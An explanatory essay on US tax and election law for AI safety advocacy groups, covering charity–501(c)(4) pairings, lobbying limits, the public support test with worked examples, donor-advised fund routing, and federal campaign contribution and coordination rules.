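Many advocacy groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4) organization. The charity takes deductible gifts and general support from foundations. It does the research, public education, work with federal agencies and some of the lobbying. The 501(c)(4) organization does the rest of the lobbying and any election work.

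A charity and its affiliated 501(c)(4) organization are separate legal entities with their own bank accounts and tax returns, but they often share an office, a leader and much of their staff. They usually sign an agreement to divide the costs. Suppose a policy director earns $200,000 and spends 60 percent of the year on the charity's research and 40 percent on lobbying for the 501(c)(4) organization. The director records these hours, and the 501(c)(4) organization pays $80,000 of the salary and a similar share of the director's office costs. If the charity paid the full salary, $80,000 of it would count toward the charity's own lobbying limit. If the charity paid for time the director spent helping a candidate, it would break the absolute ban on election work.

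Money can move more freely from the 501(c)(4) organization to the charity. The 501(c)(4) may pay for the charity's research, because nothing prevents it from spending on charitable work. Groups seldom want to do this, since money that can pay for unlimited lobbying is harder to raise.

The Center for Responsible Innovation, a charity, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) organization, are one such pair in AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a separate grant to each of $3 million over two years for general support. It described the Center as working on policy research, education and the promotion of AI issues, and called Americans for Responsible Innovation an advocacy organization.

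The two grants look identical, but they pay for very different amounts of lobbying. If the Center had no other income and spent $1.5 million a year, the 501(h) election would let it spend $225,000 a year on lobbying, or $450,000 over the two years. Only $112,500 of that could go to grassroots lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation could spend the whole $3 million on direct or grassroots lobbying.

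A private foundation could have made the first grant but not the second, because it cannot give general support to a 501(c)(4) organization. A donor-advised fund could not have made the second grant either. A funder that wants to make both grants needs another source of money for the second, such as an individual, a company or its own 501(c)(4) organization.

The Center's $3 million is still just as useful for policy work that is not lobbying. If an AI policy is decided mainly by federal agencies, the charity may be able to do nearly everything the 501(c)(4) organization could.

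### How much lobbying foundation money can sustain

Foundations could lawfully provide all the money a public charity spends on lobbying, as long as the charity has enough separate sources of support to keep its public charity status. A charity with a $5 million annual budget, funded entirely by general support grants from foundations, could spend $400,000 of that money on lobbying every year. That might pay for two or three experienced lobbyists, enough for a serious presence on a single issue such as AI safety.

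The total amount that charities can spend on lobbying depends on how foundations divide their grants. If foundations gave $50 million a year to one charity, it could spend $1 million on lobbying. If they split the same sum equally among ten independent charities, the ten could spend $4 million in total. Foundations that want more lobbying for AI safety therefore have some reason to support several medium-sized charities, although each one needs its own director and accounts.

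Foundations have much less control than individual donors over when the lobbying happens and what it is about. If an AI bill comes up for a vote next month, a foundation cannot give a charity $200,000 to help pass it, because the grant would be earmarked for lobbying. It can only give general support in advance and hope the charity chooses to work on the bill. An individual could immediately give a 501(c)(4) organization $200,000 to help pass the bill.

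Large public lobbying campaigns are also out of reach for charities. Suppose advocates want to spend $10 million in one year on advertisements that ask viewers to call their senators about an AI bill. Under the 501(h) election, no charity may spend more than $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, so the campaign would need forty charities, each with an annual budget of at least $17 million, or at least $680 million combined. One 501(c)(4) organization could run the same campaign with $10 million from individuals or companies.

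## Why a charity needs more than one large donor

Foundation money can support a charity's lobbying only while the charity remains a public charity. If nearly all of its money comes from one foundation, it may become a private foundation itself, and would then owe the excise tax on any lobbying. Most charities avoid this by passing the public support test, which measures how much of their support over five years counts as coming from the public. According to the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), the test is meant to ensure that a charity does not depend on a few large donors.

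Churches, schools and hospitals don't have to take the test, because they are public charities no matter who pays for them. The theory, according to Leff (2026) in *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right*, is that parishioners, students and patients have their own stake in these institutions and make it harder for donors to abuse them. One foundation could therefore pay for a whole AI safety center at a university without endangering the university's status, but an independent research group with the same staff and funder would have to pass the test.

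### The formula

The charity adds up its support for the current tax year and the four years before it. It passes if public support is at least one third of total support. Public support is the sum of three things:

- government grants, in full
- grants from most other public charities, in full
- each private donor's gifts, up to 2 percent of the charity's total support

Private donors include individuals, companies, private foundations and 501(c)(4) organizations. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group that pays for its sister charity's research therefore does little to raise the charity's public support percentage. Related donors, such as members of one family, share a single 2 percent cap.

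Fees that a charity earns from its charitable work, such as course fees, are left out of both public support and total support. Investment income counts toward total support but not public support, which makes the test harder to pass for a charity with a large endowment. Government money counts in full as public support only if it is a grant, because payment for services is a kind of fee. The IRS's *Publicly Supported Organizations*, a training text from 1980, notes that support from foreign governments can count too. A British government grant to an American AI safety charity could therefore raise the public share of the charity's total support.

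Suppose a charity received $10 million over five years, all of it in gifts and grants. The cap for each private donor is 2 percent of that, or $200,000.

| Source | Amount | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $7,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Five unrelated donors, $400,000 each | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Small gifts | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

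The charity scores 22 percent. One third of $10 million is $3.33 million, so it seems to need another $1.13 million in small gifts. In fact it needs more, because new gifts also increase the total. They raise the 2 percent cap as well, which helps a little, since slightly more of each large donor's money then counts. If *x* is the amount of new small gifts in millions of dollars, the charity reaches one third when:

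1 + *x* + 6 × 0.02 × (10 + *x*) = (10 + *x*) ÷ 3

The left side is the small gifts plus the capped contributions of the six large donors. The solution is about $1.44 million.

A "small" gift in this calculation can be large. A donor's gifts count in full if they total no more than the cap, which in this example is $200,000 over five years, or $40,000 a year. Seven people giving about $206,000 each could supply the missing $1.44 million, because their gifts would raise the cap to about $229,000. A charity can even pass with no small gifts, since seventeen unrelated donors who each give at least 2 percent of the total bring its public support to 34 percent.

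### What a small dollar permits

Small gifts let a charity accept more money from a large funder without failing the test. Suppose a charity has one large funder and all its other donors are small. The large funder's money counts toward the test only up to 2 percent of total support. To reach one third, small donors must supply the other 31.33 percent, which leaves 68.67 percent for the large funder. Dividing 68.67 by 31.33 gives 2.19, so each dollar of small gifts lets the charity accept about $2.19 from the large funder.

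A charity whose public support falls below one third can sometimes keep its public charity status with as little as 10 percent. At 10 percent, small donors must supply only 8 percent of the total, and the large funder can supply the other 92 percent, or $11.50 for each dollar from small donors.

With several large donors, each small dollar goes further, because every large donor adds another 2 percent.

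| Unrelated donors above the cap | Large money per small dollar, at one third | Large money per small dollar, at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.19 | $11.50 |
| 2 | $2.41 | $15.67 |
| 5 | $3.29 | No small gifts needed |
| 10 | $6.50 | No small gifts needed |
| 17 | No small gifts needed | No small gifts needed |

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this argument to ask for small gifts. In its summer 2011 fundraising drive, a group of larger donors promised to match every gift until August 31, up to a total of $125,000, according to MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). An appeal from the institute that circulated among its supporters at the time gave the public support test as one reason to donate. The institute explained that a charity with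 one donor would score only 2 percent on the test, and one with two donors at most 4 percent. It said it was running short of public support, and small gifts would let it accept more from its major supporters.

The public support test is a better argument for small gifts than the match itself. Donors who promise to match gifts would often have given the money anyway, in which case the small gift brings in no extra money. The test is a legal limit, and a charity close to it may have to turn down a large gift unless it finds more small ones. If the institute had been exactly at the one-third threshold with one large funder, $125,000 in small gifts would have let it accept about $274,000 more from that funder.

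But a small gift brings in more foundation money only if the charity is near the limit, the foundation wants to give more, and there is no easier way around the limit. A charity with a ratio of 60 percent gains no useful room for foundation money from another small gift. Donors can check a charity's ratio each year on Schedule A of its public tax return.

### Passing with less than one third

In the example, only 22 percent of the charity's support counts as public, so the charity fails the one-third test. It could still qualify under the facts-and-circumstances test, which has two fixed requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Public support must be at least 10 percent of the total, and the charity must keep trying to attract more public support, for example by continuously asking the public for gifts. A young charity may begin by asking only the people most likely to provide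 seed money.

The IRS then considers whether the charity resembles a publicly supported organization in other ways. The closer its score is to 10 percent, the stronger the rest of its case must be. Several of the factors suit an AI research group fairly well:

- The board represents the public interest more than the donors' interests. Experts in the charity's field count toward this.
- The charity regularly publishes scholarly studies that universities or the public use widely.
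- Its support comes from a representative number of people and not almost entirely from one family. The IRS takes into account that a specialized field may appeal to few donors.

A charity does not have to satisfy every factor. It makes its case in writing on Schedule A. An example in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* involves a charity with only 15 percent public support. A group with 22 percent public support, an independent board, widely read research and a real fundraising program would have a good case, while a group with 11 percent and a board chosen by its main funder would have a weak one.

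The 10 percent line gives a large funder far more room. If the five $400,000 donors and the small donors in the example gave the same amounts as before, the foundation could give only about $1.69 million before the charity's public support fell below one third of its total support, but it could give $34.5 million before that share fell below 10 percent. Relying on the 10 percent line is less certain, however, because the charity must also qualify on its circumstances, which the IRS can judge differently, while the one-third test is only arithmetic.

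Section 509(a)(2) of the tax code offers an alternative test, which Congress added in 1969 for charities, such as theaters, that earn much of their income from their charitable work. More than one third of a charity's support must come from public sources, including ticket sales, course fees and similar income. No more than one third may come from investments and unrelated business. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026), a charity may use whichever test it passes in a given year, even if its original IRS letter named the other one.

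This alternative test is usually worse for a charity that relies on large gifts. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test* explains that gifts from board members and substantial contributors do not count as public support. A substantial contributor is a private donor who has given more than $5,000 and more than 2 percent of everything the charity has received since it began. Donors who reach that level generally remain substantial contributors, even if the charity later grows and their share falls below 2 percent. If the charity in the example is five years old, the foundation and all five $400,000 donors are substantial contributors. Only the $1 million in small gifts counts, so the charity scores 10 percent. A charity that scores below one third has no other way to pass the alternative test.

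Groups that depend on government contracts can fail both tests. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization received $500,000 over five years from the Department of Transportation for research on a vehicle, and $5,000 in small gifts, mostly from employees and business associates. If the IRS left out the contract, the organization's public support would be 100 percent. A special rule keeps charities from passing this way if they get almost all their support from fees and very little from the public. The organization would also fail under section 509(a)(2), because fees from any one agency or customer count as public support only up to $5,000 a year or 1 percent of that year's support, whichever is greater. A nonprofit that tested AI models under a single federal contract would have the same problem.

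### Tipping and unusual grants

Without the foundation's $7 million, the charity in the example would have $3 million in support and a cap of $60,000. If no small donor had given more than that, the charity would score 43 percent and easily pass the public support test. The foundation's grant lowers the score to 22 percent. Lawyers call it "tipping" when one large gift causes a charity to fail the test.

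A charity may leave a gift out of both public and total support if it qualifies as an unusual grant. The gift must be unexpectedly large and threaten the charity's status, and the charity's public support must have attracted the donor. The rule is mainly for donors with no close connection to the charity. If the $7 million qualified, the score would return to 43 percent.

A charity can ask the IRS to decide whether a grant counts as unusual before it accepts the money. *Private Letter Ruling 202550047* (2025) treated a large bequest of a building and cash as an unusual grant. *Determination Letter 202623021* (2026) approved the same treatment for a special one-time grant offered to a charity whose federal funding had ended. The grant was meant to replace the lost money, and the donor had previously given the charity modest amounts. Neither letter is a precedent for other charities, but the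 second could interest AI research groups that lose government grants.

The exception does not fit the usual case in AI safety, where one foundation supports a group year after year, because the money is no longer unexpected by the second or third grant. When the Treasury revised the rules in 2011, a commenter asked it to treat multi-year grants from private foundations more favorably. The Treasury refused, saying it saw no reason to exclude a large gift just because the donor paid it over several years.

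The commenter was worried that many charities record a grant when the funder promises it, not when the money arrives. They must use the same method for the public support test, so if a foundation promises $6 million over three years, such a charity counts nearly all of it in the first year. The Treasury replied that the test's five-year window, which replaced a four-year one, softens the effect. It does to some extent, but a large promise still lowers the charity's score on the test for five years, even if the charity spends the money in three.

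### When a charity loses its status

A charity that passes the public support test for one year also keeps its public charity status for the following year, so it becomes a private foundation only if it fails two years in a row. For example, if an established charity with a calendar tax year passed in 2026 and then failed in 2027 because of a very large grant, it would still be a public charity in 2027 and would lose that status only if it failed again in 2028.

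| Year | Result for the five years ending then | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Pass | Public charity |
| 2027 | Fail | Still a public charity, because it passed in 2026 |
| 2028 | Fail | Private foundation for limited purposes, mainly the tax on investment income and the annual return |
| 2029 | | Private foundation for all purposes |

Here "fail" means the charity passes neither the one-third test nor any of the alternatives. The delay gives the charity time to recover, because once it calculates its score for 2027, it has most of 2028 to raise more small gifts. After a commenter pointed out that charities cannot always predict their support, the Treasury added the limited treatment in the second year.

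New charities have more time to meet the public support test. A charity is a public charity for its first five years if the IRS accepts, when it applies, that it can reasonably expect enough public support, whether or not that support arrives. In its sixth year, it can pass the test using its support from either years one to five or years two to six. If it fails on both, it is a private foundation for limited purposes in the sixth year and for all purposes from the seventh. A new AI policy group can therefore depend on one foundation for several years if it has a believable plan to find other donors.

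Becoming a private foundation would have serious consequences for a group that does policy work. The charity in the example spends about $2 million a year, and under the 501(h) election it could spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. As a private foundation, it could not make the election and would owe the 20 percent tax on all its lobbying spending. It would also pay tax on its investment income, have to distribute a minimum amount each year, and face much stricter rules on dealings with insiders.

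Raising money would become harder too. Other foundations would generally have to exercise expenditure responsibility over their grants to the organization. Donors who gave property such as shares in a private company could usually deduct only what they had paid for it, not its current value. To regain public charity status, the organization would have to notify the IRS in advance and then meet the requirements for 60 months in a row.

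A foundation whose grant causes a charity to lose its public charity status usually faces no penalty. *Tipping and the Public Support Test*, a legal note for grantmakers, lists the conditions for this protection, including that the foundation must not control the charity. The same conditions protect a foundation when a charity loses its tax exemption for lobbying too much. Donors can also protect themselves by getting a signed statement from the charity, with five years of financial data, that the gift will not change its status. The charity's founders and managers cannot rely on such a statement.

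The public support test sets no maximum share for one funder. A foundation can lawfully provide two thirds of a charity's support, or even nine tenths if the facts and circumstances are favorable. A foundation that limits its grants to a third or half of a group's budget may say that it is protecting the group from tipping. Sometimes it is, but the limit is still the foundation's choice, as are the ceilings that some grantees set on one funder's share.

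### Money that passes through another charity

Leff considers the test easy to meet for charities that rely on contributions. In his example, one donor gives $686,000 of a charity's $1 million in support, and other donors need to give only $314,000 to bring the charity's public support to 33.4 percent. A group with a narrow cause and few supporters could still struggle to raise that $314,000. However, its large funder may not need to give directly.

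Grants from ordinary public charities count in full as public support because the IRS treats the money as coming indirectly from the public, even if it originally came from one rich person. Grants from donor-advised funds also count in full because the funds' sponsors are public charities. Every.org, an online giving platform, tells charities that its grants may count as public support in *Does each donation from Every.org count towards our public support test?* (2024).

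The result can be very different for the same $10 million.

| How the money arrives | Public support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All directly from the donors | $2.2 million | 22% |
| The five $400,000 gifts come from donor-advised funds | $3.2 million | 32% |
| The $7 million comes from a public charity or donor-advised fund instead of a private foundation | $9 million | 90% |

In the second row, the charity needs only about $194,000 more in small gifts to reach one third, instead of $1.44 million. The five donors have given the same amount and probably chose the charity for the same reasons. In the third row, the charity has no problem, although it depends on a single source for 70 percent of its money.

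The main restriction is on earmarking. If a donor gives money to a public charity on the understanding, stated or implied, that it will go to a particular group, the 2 percent cap applies as if the donor had given to that group directly. A foundation that gives $7 million to a community foundation with instructions to pass it on cannot expect the full amount to count. This restriction does not apply to an intermediary that collects money for AI safety in general and chooses the recipients itself.

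The distinction is small for a donor-advised fund, because the sponsor almost always makes the grant that the donor recommends. Leff calls this a loophole and gives the example of a donor who puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund and recommends that the sponsor give it all to a new charity that the donor controls. The new charity would have 100 percent public support, so it could lobby within the limits for public charities, which a private foundation with the same donor could not do.

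Leff's real example is the 85 Fund, a charity controlled by the conservative activist Leonard Leo. Drawing on an article by Dan Petegorsky, he describes how money went from a 501(c)(4) organization that Leo also controls, through a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable, to the 85 Fund. This money made up almost all of the 85 Fund's revenue. If the 501(c)(4) had given it directly, the 85 Fund would have failed the test.

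Sponsors can refuse grants to organizations the donor controls. Schwab Charitable, now called DAFgiving360, "generally" will not approve them, though its policy did not stop the grants to the 85 Fund. Fidelity Charitable reserves the right to decline a grant if it cannot confirm that the donor does not control the recipient. Sponsors set these policies themselves, and the policies matter little to most donors, who do not control the groups they support.

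### Proposals to change how these grants count

The government has considered closing this route since 2017, when the IRS announced that it might change the public support test to stop people from using donor-advised funds to avoid the private foundation rules. Under the plan, according to the National Law Review, a charity would have to treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the donor behind it, and all anonymous grants as gifts from one person. Money the sponsor gave on its own initiative would still count in full.

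In the example, if the five $400,000 donors used donor-advised funds and gave their names, the charity's score would fall from 32 percent to 22 percent. If they all stayed anonymous, they would share a single cap and the score would be 14 percent. The lower score for anonymous gifts could be a problem for groups whose supporters work at AI companies and prefer not to be named.

No such rule has taken effect. The Treasury still listed the project in its planned guidance for 2024–2025 but dropped it from the 2025–2026 list, according to EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025). EY could not tell whether work on it would continue. KPMG (2025) reports that the government said some earlier projects did not fit the new plan's priorities. In May 2026, the Council on Foundations asked for further work on donor-advised funds but did not mention public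 support in its *Recommendations for 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan Notice 2026-23* (2026). Congress did not pass the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, a 2021 Senate bill that would have written the 2017 proposal into the tax code.

Charities can therefore still count these grants in full. A group that relies on them would be wise to know its score without them, since the test covers the past five years and a future rule might apply to grants it has already received.

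### What this means for a donor's choice

The public support test gives individual donors an advantage over foundations in a narrow set of cases. The charity most likely to benefit is more than five years old, gets most of its money directly from one private foundation, and has too few other donors to make a good case under the 10 percent test. If its public support is just one-third of its total and the foundation is ready to give more, an individual's $10,000 could let it accept another $21,900 from the foundation. If the foundation would otherwise have given that $21,900 to an equally good group, redirecting it to this charity does no additional good.

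Individuals can also help through a donor-advised fund. A donor who already has money in one can recommend a grant of any size, and under the current rule all of it counts toward the test. A personal check also counts in full if the gift is below the 2 percent cap.

The public support test applies only to 501(c)(3) charities, so one individual or company can fund an entire 501(c)(4) organization indefinitely without changing its tax status. Public First Action, for example, did not have to find any small donors because of the $20 million it received from Anthropic. A small gift to a 501(c)(4) organization adds to its budget but does not affect how much it can legally accept from other donors.

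## Who may pay for election campaigns

The public support test discourages a charity from depending on one donor. Federal election law similarly limits a candidate's dependence on one donor by capping what each person may give. Charities and foundations may not give candidates anything.

### The ban on charities

A charity breaks the ban if it gives money to a campaign or publishes a statement for or against a candidate. The IRS can then revoke its tax exemption. The charity also owes a 10 percent tax on what it spent, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes 2.5 percent, according to PolicyRisk's *§4955 Taxes on Political Expenditures of Section 501(c)(3) Organizations*. The statute, *Section 4955*, caps the manager's tax at $5,000 for each expenditure. The charity must correct the spending by recovering as much of the money as possible, adopting safeguards against a repeat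 and taking any further steps the IRS requires. If it does not, it owes another 100 percent of what it spent. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50 percent, up to $10,000.

If an AI safety charity spends $200,000 on advertisements praising a candidate who wrote an AI bill, it owes $20,000 in tax, and a director who knowingly approved the advertisements owes $5,000. If the charity refuses to correct the spending, it owes another $200,000 under the 100 percent tax. It can avoid that tax even if it cannot get the money back, by taking the other corrective steps. Losing its exemption could cost it far more, because donors could no longer deduct their gifts.

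Private foundations had paid a tax on election spending since 1969, but until 1987 the only penalty for public charities was revocation of their tax-exempt status, according to the Federal Register (1994). Spending taxed under section 4955 is exempt from the foundation tax in section 4945, so a foundation does not pay both taxes on the same spending.

The ban covers organizations but not their employees. A foundation's employees may give their own money to candidates if they do not use the foundation's name or resources to support a candidate. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found contributions to congressional candidates from employees of Coefficient Giving, which could not itself have used charitable money this way.

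### Voter registration

The foundation tax matters most for voter registration. A public charity may run a nonpartisan registration drive with its own money, but a foundation that pays for one usually owes the tax. Section 4945 makes an exception for grants to a charity that meets all of these conditions:

- Its work is nonpartisan, covers at least five states and is not limited to one election period.
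- It spends nearly all its income directly on its charitable work.
- Nearly all its support, apart from investment income, comes from the public, government and exempt organizations, with no more than a quarter from any one exempt organization.
- Investment income makes up no more than half its support.
- Its donors do not restrict their gifts for registration drives to particular states or to one election.

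These conditions would rule out a repeat of the Ford Foundation's voter registration grant in Cleveland. They would also stop a foundation from registering voters only in a congressional district where AI policy is an issue. The exception does not cover get-out-the-vote drives, but they do not need it, because section 4945 taxes them only if they are meant to influence the result of an election. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* lists them among the nonpartisan work open to charities.

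### Churches and enforcement

The IRS still enforces the ban, but cases are rare. Its *Determination Letter 202535013* (2025) revoked the exemption of a charity that had broken the ban "on multiple occasions". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026) cites a government audit that counted 205 charities investigated for campaign activity in fiscal years 2010 to 2017, or about 26 a year.

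Recent disputes have mostly been about churches. In August 2024, two churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS, arguing that the ban violates freedom of speech and religion. The ban is often called the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, who proposed it as a senator. The government defended the ban at first, but after the change of administration in 2025, it joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to approve an agreement that would stop the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches.

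A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, because Congress has barred courts from blocking most taxes before the IRS collects them. The plaintiffs appealed. In September, the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agreed with them, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). The Treasury has promised guidance for religious organizations. In its view, a house of worship does not break the ban when it speaks to its own congregation about matters of faith in connection with services.

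None of this has helped AI safety charities so far. The agreement would have covered two churches, and the promised guidance is for religious organizations. A ruling that the ban violates free speech could also apply to secular charities, but the Supreme Court has never considered that question, and the federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the ban, citing *Regan*. The Free Speech Fairness Act, which members of Congress have repeatedly introduced without success, would let all charities comment on candidates in the course of their normal work. It would not let a charity pay for an advertising campaign, because it allows only trivial extra spending.

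### What a 501(c)(4) organization may spend

Election work must not be a 501(c)(4) organization's primary activity, but no law or regulation defines "primary" as a percentage. Many advisers interpret the rule to mean that election work must make up less than half of the group's spending, though the IRS can also consider other circumstances.

Lobbying counts as social welfare work, so a group that lobbies more can also spend more on elections. On the common reading, a group that spends $6 million on lobbying and public education could spend almost $6 million on elections, including any gifts to super PACs. A donor who cares only about an election does better to give directly to a super PAC, which can spend the whole gift on that election.

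Chung notes that these groups may owe tax on their political spending. The tax is 21 percent of election spending or net investment income, whichever is smaller. A group that spent $4 million on elections and earned $100,000 in interest would owe about $21,000. Most advocacy groups spend their donations fairly quickly and earn little investment income, so the tax is usually small. The groups must also report their political activities on a schedule to their annual tax return, which the public can read.

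### The federal limits

The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per election on what an individual can give a candidate for Congress or president. Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the primary and general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000. Spouses have separate limits. The FEC adjusts this limit and those for national parties for inflation in odd-numbered years, so it should announce new figures in early 2027.

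The table shows how much one person could give to support candidates in the 2026 elections, and how many people would have to give the maximum to raise $7 million.

| Recipient | Limit for one person | Total over 2025 and 2026 | Donors needed for $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | $7,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary PAC, which may give to candidates | $5,000 per year | $10,000 | 700 |
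| One national party committee | $44,300 per year | $88,600 | 80 |
| All three national committees of one party | $132,900 per year | $265,800 | 27 |
| Super PAC | None | No limit | 1 |
| 501(c)(4) organization | None | No limit | 1 |

A party's three national committees are its main committee and its campaign committees for the House and the Senate. Each committee also has special accounts for purposes such as buildings and legal disputes, and each account can take another $132,900 a year.

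Companies may not give their own money to candidates or national parties. A company's PAC is funded mainly by voluntary gifts from employees and shareholders, and once established it may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. An AI company's PAC can therefore give a candidate at most $10,000 for a primary and a general election, however rich the company is, while two of its engineers can give a combined $14,000.

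The ban on gifts from federal contractors to super PACs may not last, because some FEC commissioners and a federal court have doubted that it is constitutional. The ban does not apply to a contractor's employees, who may give their own money.

The ban on election funding by foreign nationals also covers people who live in the United States on temporary visas. An AI researcher on such a visa may not give to a candidate, a party or a super PAC, though a colleague with a green card may. The researcher can still give to a charity or fund a 501(c)(4) organization's lobbying of Congress, provided that none of the money goes to elections.

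### Why one rich donor cannot replace a thousand

Even a billionaire may give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election combined. A thousand people who each give the maximum can provide $7 million. A rich donor cannot legally do the same by giving $7,000 each to a thousand employees to pass on, because contributing in another person's name is a crime.

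Astral Codex Ten, a blog read by many people in AI safety, used this arithmetic to argue for organizing donors. It pointed out that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, includes thousands of fairly well-off people who have pledged a tenth of their income. If a thousand of them gave $7,000 each, they could supply about as much hard money as anyone can raise for a cause. The blog compared them to supporters of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, whom it described as fairly numerous, fairly well-off and very committed. Poorer donors can be far more numerous, but it takes 280 gifts of $25 to match one of $7,000, and poorer donors are harder to organize around a less prominent race.

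The $7 million figure holds only if the candidate wins the primary. A campaign may not spend general election money on the primary, and if the candidate loses the primary, the campaign must return that money or get the donor's permission to use it differently. The same thousand donors can therefore supply only $3.5 million for a contested primary, which in a safe district often decides who goes to Congress.

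Rich donors also keep some advantages. In 2014, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on a person's total contributions, so they can give $7,000 to every candidate they like. A donor who supports 100 candidates can therefore give them $700,000 in total. The limits do not apply to candidates' own money, so a billionaire who runs for office can spend any amount on the campaign.

Super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations have no contribution limits, so one large donor can replace many small ones. A thousand people who give a super PAC $7,000 each contribute as much as one person who gives it $7 million. If a billionaire would otherwise have given that $7 million, the smaller gifts may add nothing. Contributions to a candidate's campaign are capped, so a billionaire can't make up for missing small donations there, although other small donors might.

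### Super PACs and coordination

A super PAC may raise unlimited sums because, in theory, it spends them independently of candidates. Courts have reasoned that a candidate cannot easily trade favors for spending that the campaign had no part in.

Under the FEC's rules, an advertisement is coordinated if someone other than the campaign pays for it, its content relates to the election in specified ways, and the campaign was involved. A campaign is involved if it asks for the ad, helps make decisions about it, or discusses its plans with the super PAC in enough detail to shape the ad. The cost then counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

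These rules allow a good deal of cooperation. A campaign can post its preferred message on its public website, where super PACs can read it. In 2024 the FEC also allowed outside groups to coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates.

Joint fundraising committees may weaken the rules further. Such a committee collects one large check and divides it among its members, within each member's limit. For example, a donor could write a $51,300 check to a committee formed by a House candidate and the party's House campaign committee, with $7,000 going to the candidate and $44,300 to the party. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, says in *Challenging FCC Guidance Enabling Discounted Ad Rates for Super PACs* (2026) that in 2024 the FEC approved joint committees of candidates and super PACs, and did not stop them from running campaign-style advertisements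 paid for mostly by the super PAC. The group calls such committees "an ideal vehicle for illegal coordination".

### Party money after NRSC v. FEC

Political parties can now work much more closely with candidates than super PACs can. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, decided on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Those limits had been $65,300 for most House candidates and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for Senate candidates, depending on the state's population, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

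The Court had upheld these limits in 2001, partly to stop donors from using parties to get around the limits on gifts to candidates, but the new decision overruled that ruling. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court now accepts only one reason for restricting campaign money, which is to prevent the corrupt exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of it. The Court found that the limits on gifts to candidates, public disclosure, and the earmarking rule already do enough to prevent evasion. Under the earmarking rule, money that a donor gives to a party but directs to a particular candidate counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate.

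The ruling did not change the $3,500 limit, and its reasoning partly depends on that limit. But a rich donor can now do more for a candidate indirectly. Over two years, a donor can give one party's three national committees up to $265,800, as much as about 38 people giving $7,000 each. The party can spend all of it on advertisements that a candidate helps write. However, the donor cannot choose the candidate, and party leaders may care little about AI policy.

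The ruling also does little for candidates in primaries, because the spending it freed is for general elections. Support from individuals is therefore harder to replace when two candidates of the same party compete in a primary and one favors stricter AI rules.

Super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations must still spend independently. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect them to stay popular with large donors because the limits on gifts to parties are tiny compared with what an outside group can accept. Covington thinks large donors will face more pressure to give parties the maximum, but doubts that this will make small gifts unimportant, because similar predictions after earlier changes in the law proved exaggerated.

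A later decision striking down the limits on gifts to parties, which Covington considers possible, would be the more serious threat to small donors. One billionaire could then give a party $7 million, and the party could spend it in coordination with a candidate. The earmarking rule would be the main obstacle, but donors and party officials can often understand each other without giving instructions.

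### Disclosure and the missing quorum

Campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and the FEC publishes the reports online. Future employers can search them, which matters to donors who want to work in government. Super PACs must report donors above the same threshold. A 501(c)(4) organization usually has to name only donors who gave specifically for election advertising. Donors who want to influence an election anonymously therefore have a reason to give to these groups, even though part of their gift must pay for other work.

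The FEC has been unable to enforce any of these rules for more than a year and a half. It needs four commissioners to approve an enforcement action or issue an advisory opinion, and it has two, both Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, with nearly a third approaching the five-year deadline for bringing them. On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate, which will probably confirm them before Democrats take control in January.

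Confirming both would bring the FEC to exactly four members. Since an enforcement action needs four votes, any one commissioner could block it.

Garrett (2025) explained in a report for Congress that the limits still apply while the FEC lacks a quorum. The FEC can pursue old violations once it has a quorum, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The gap mostly benefits groups that test the coordination rules, because those cases depend on the judgment of commissioners, and too few are in office. By contrast, an individual who gives a candidate $10,000 has plainly broken the limit, and the campaign will normally have to refund the excess.

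### Why campaigns prefer hard money

Candidates can spend hard money on whatever the campaign needs, including staff, offices, travel and polling. A super PAC cannot pay a campaign's staff and mostly buys advertisements. Without the campaign's help, it has to guess which voters and messages matter most.

Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded first and outside help second. His main reason was that candidates do not control super PACs, so voters may blame a candidate for a foolish or offensive advertisement that the candidate could not have stopped. Transformer also reports that super PACs spend a significant part of their money on high salaries.

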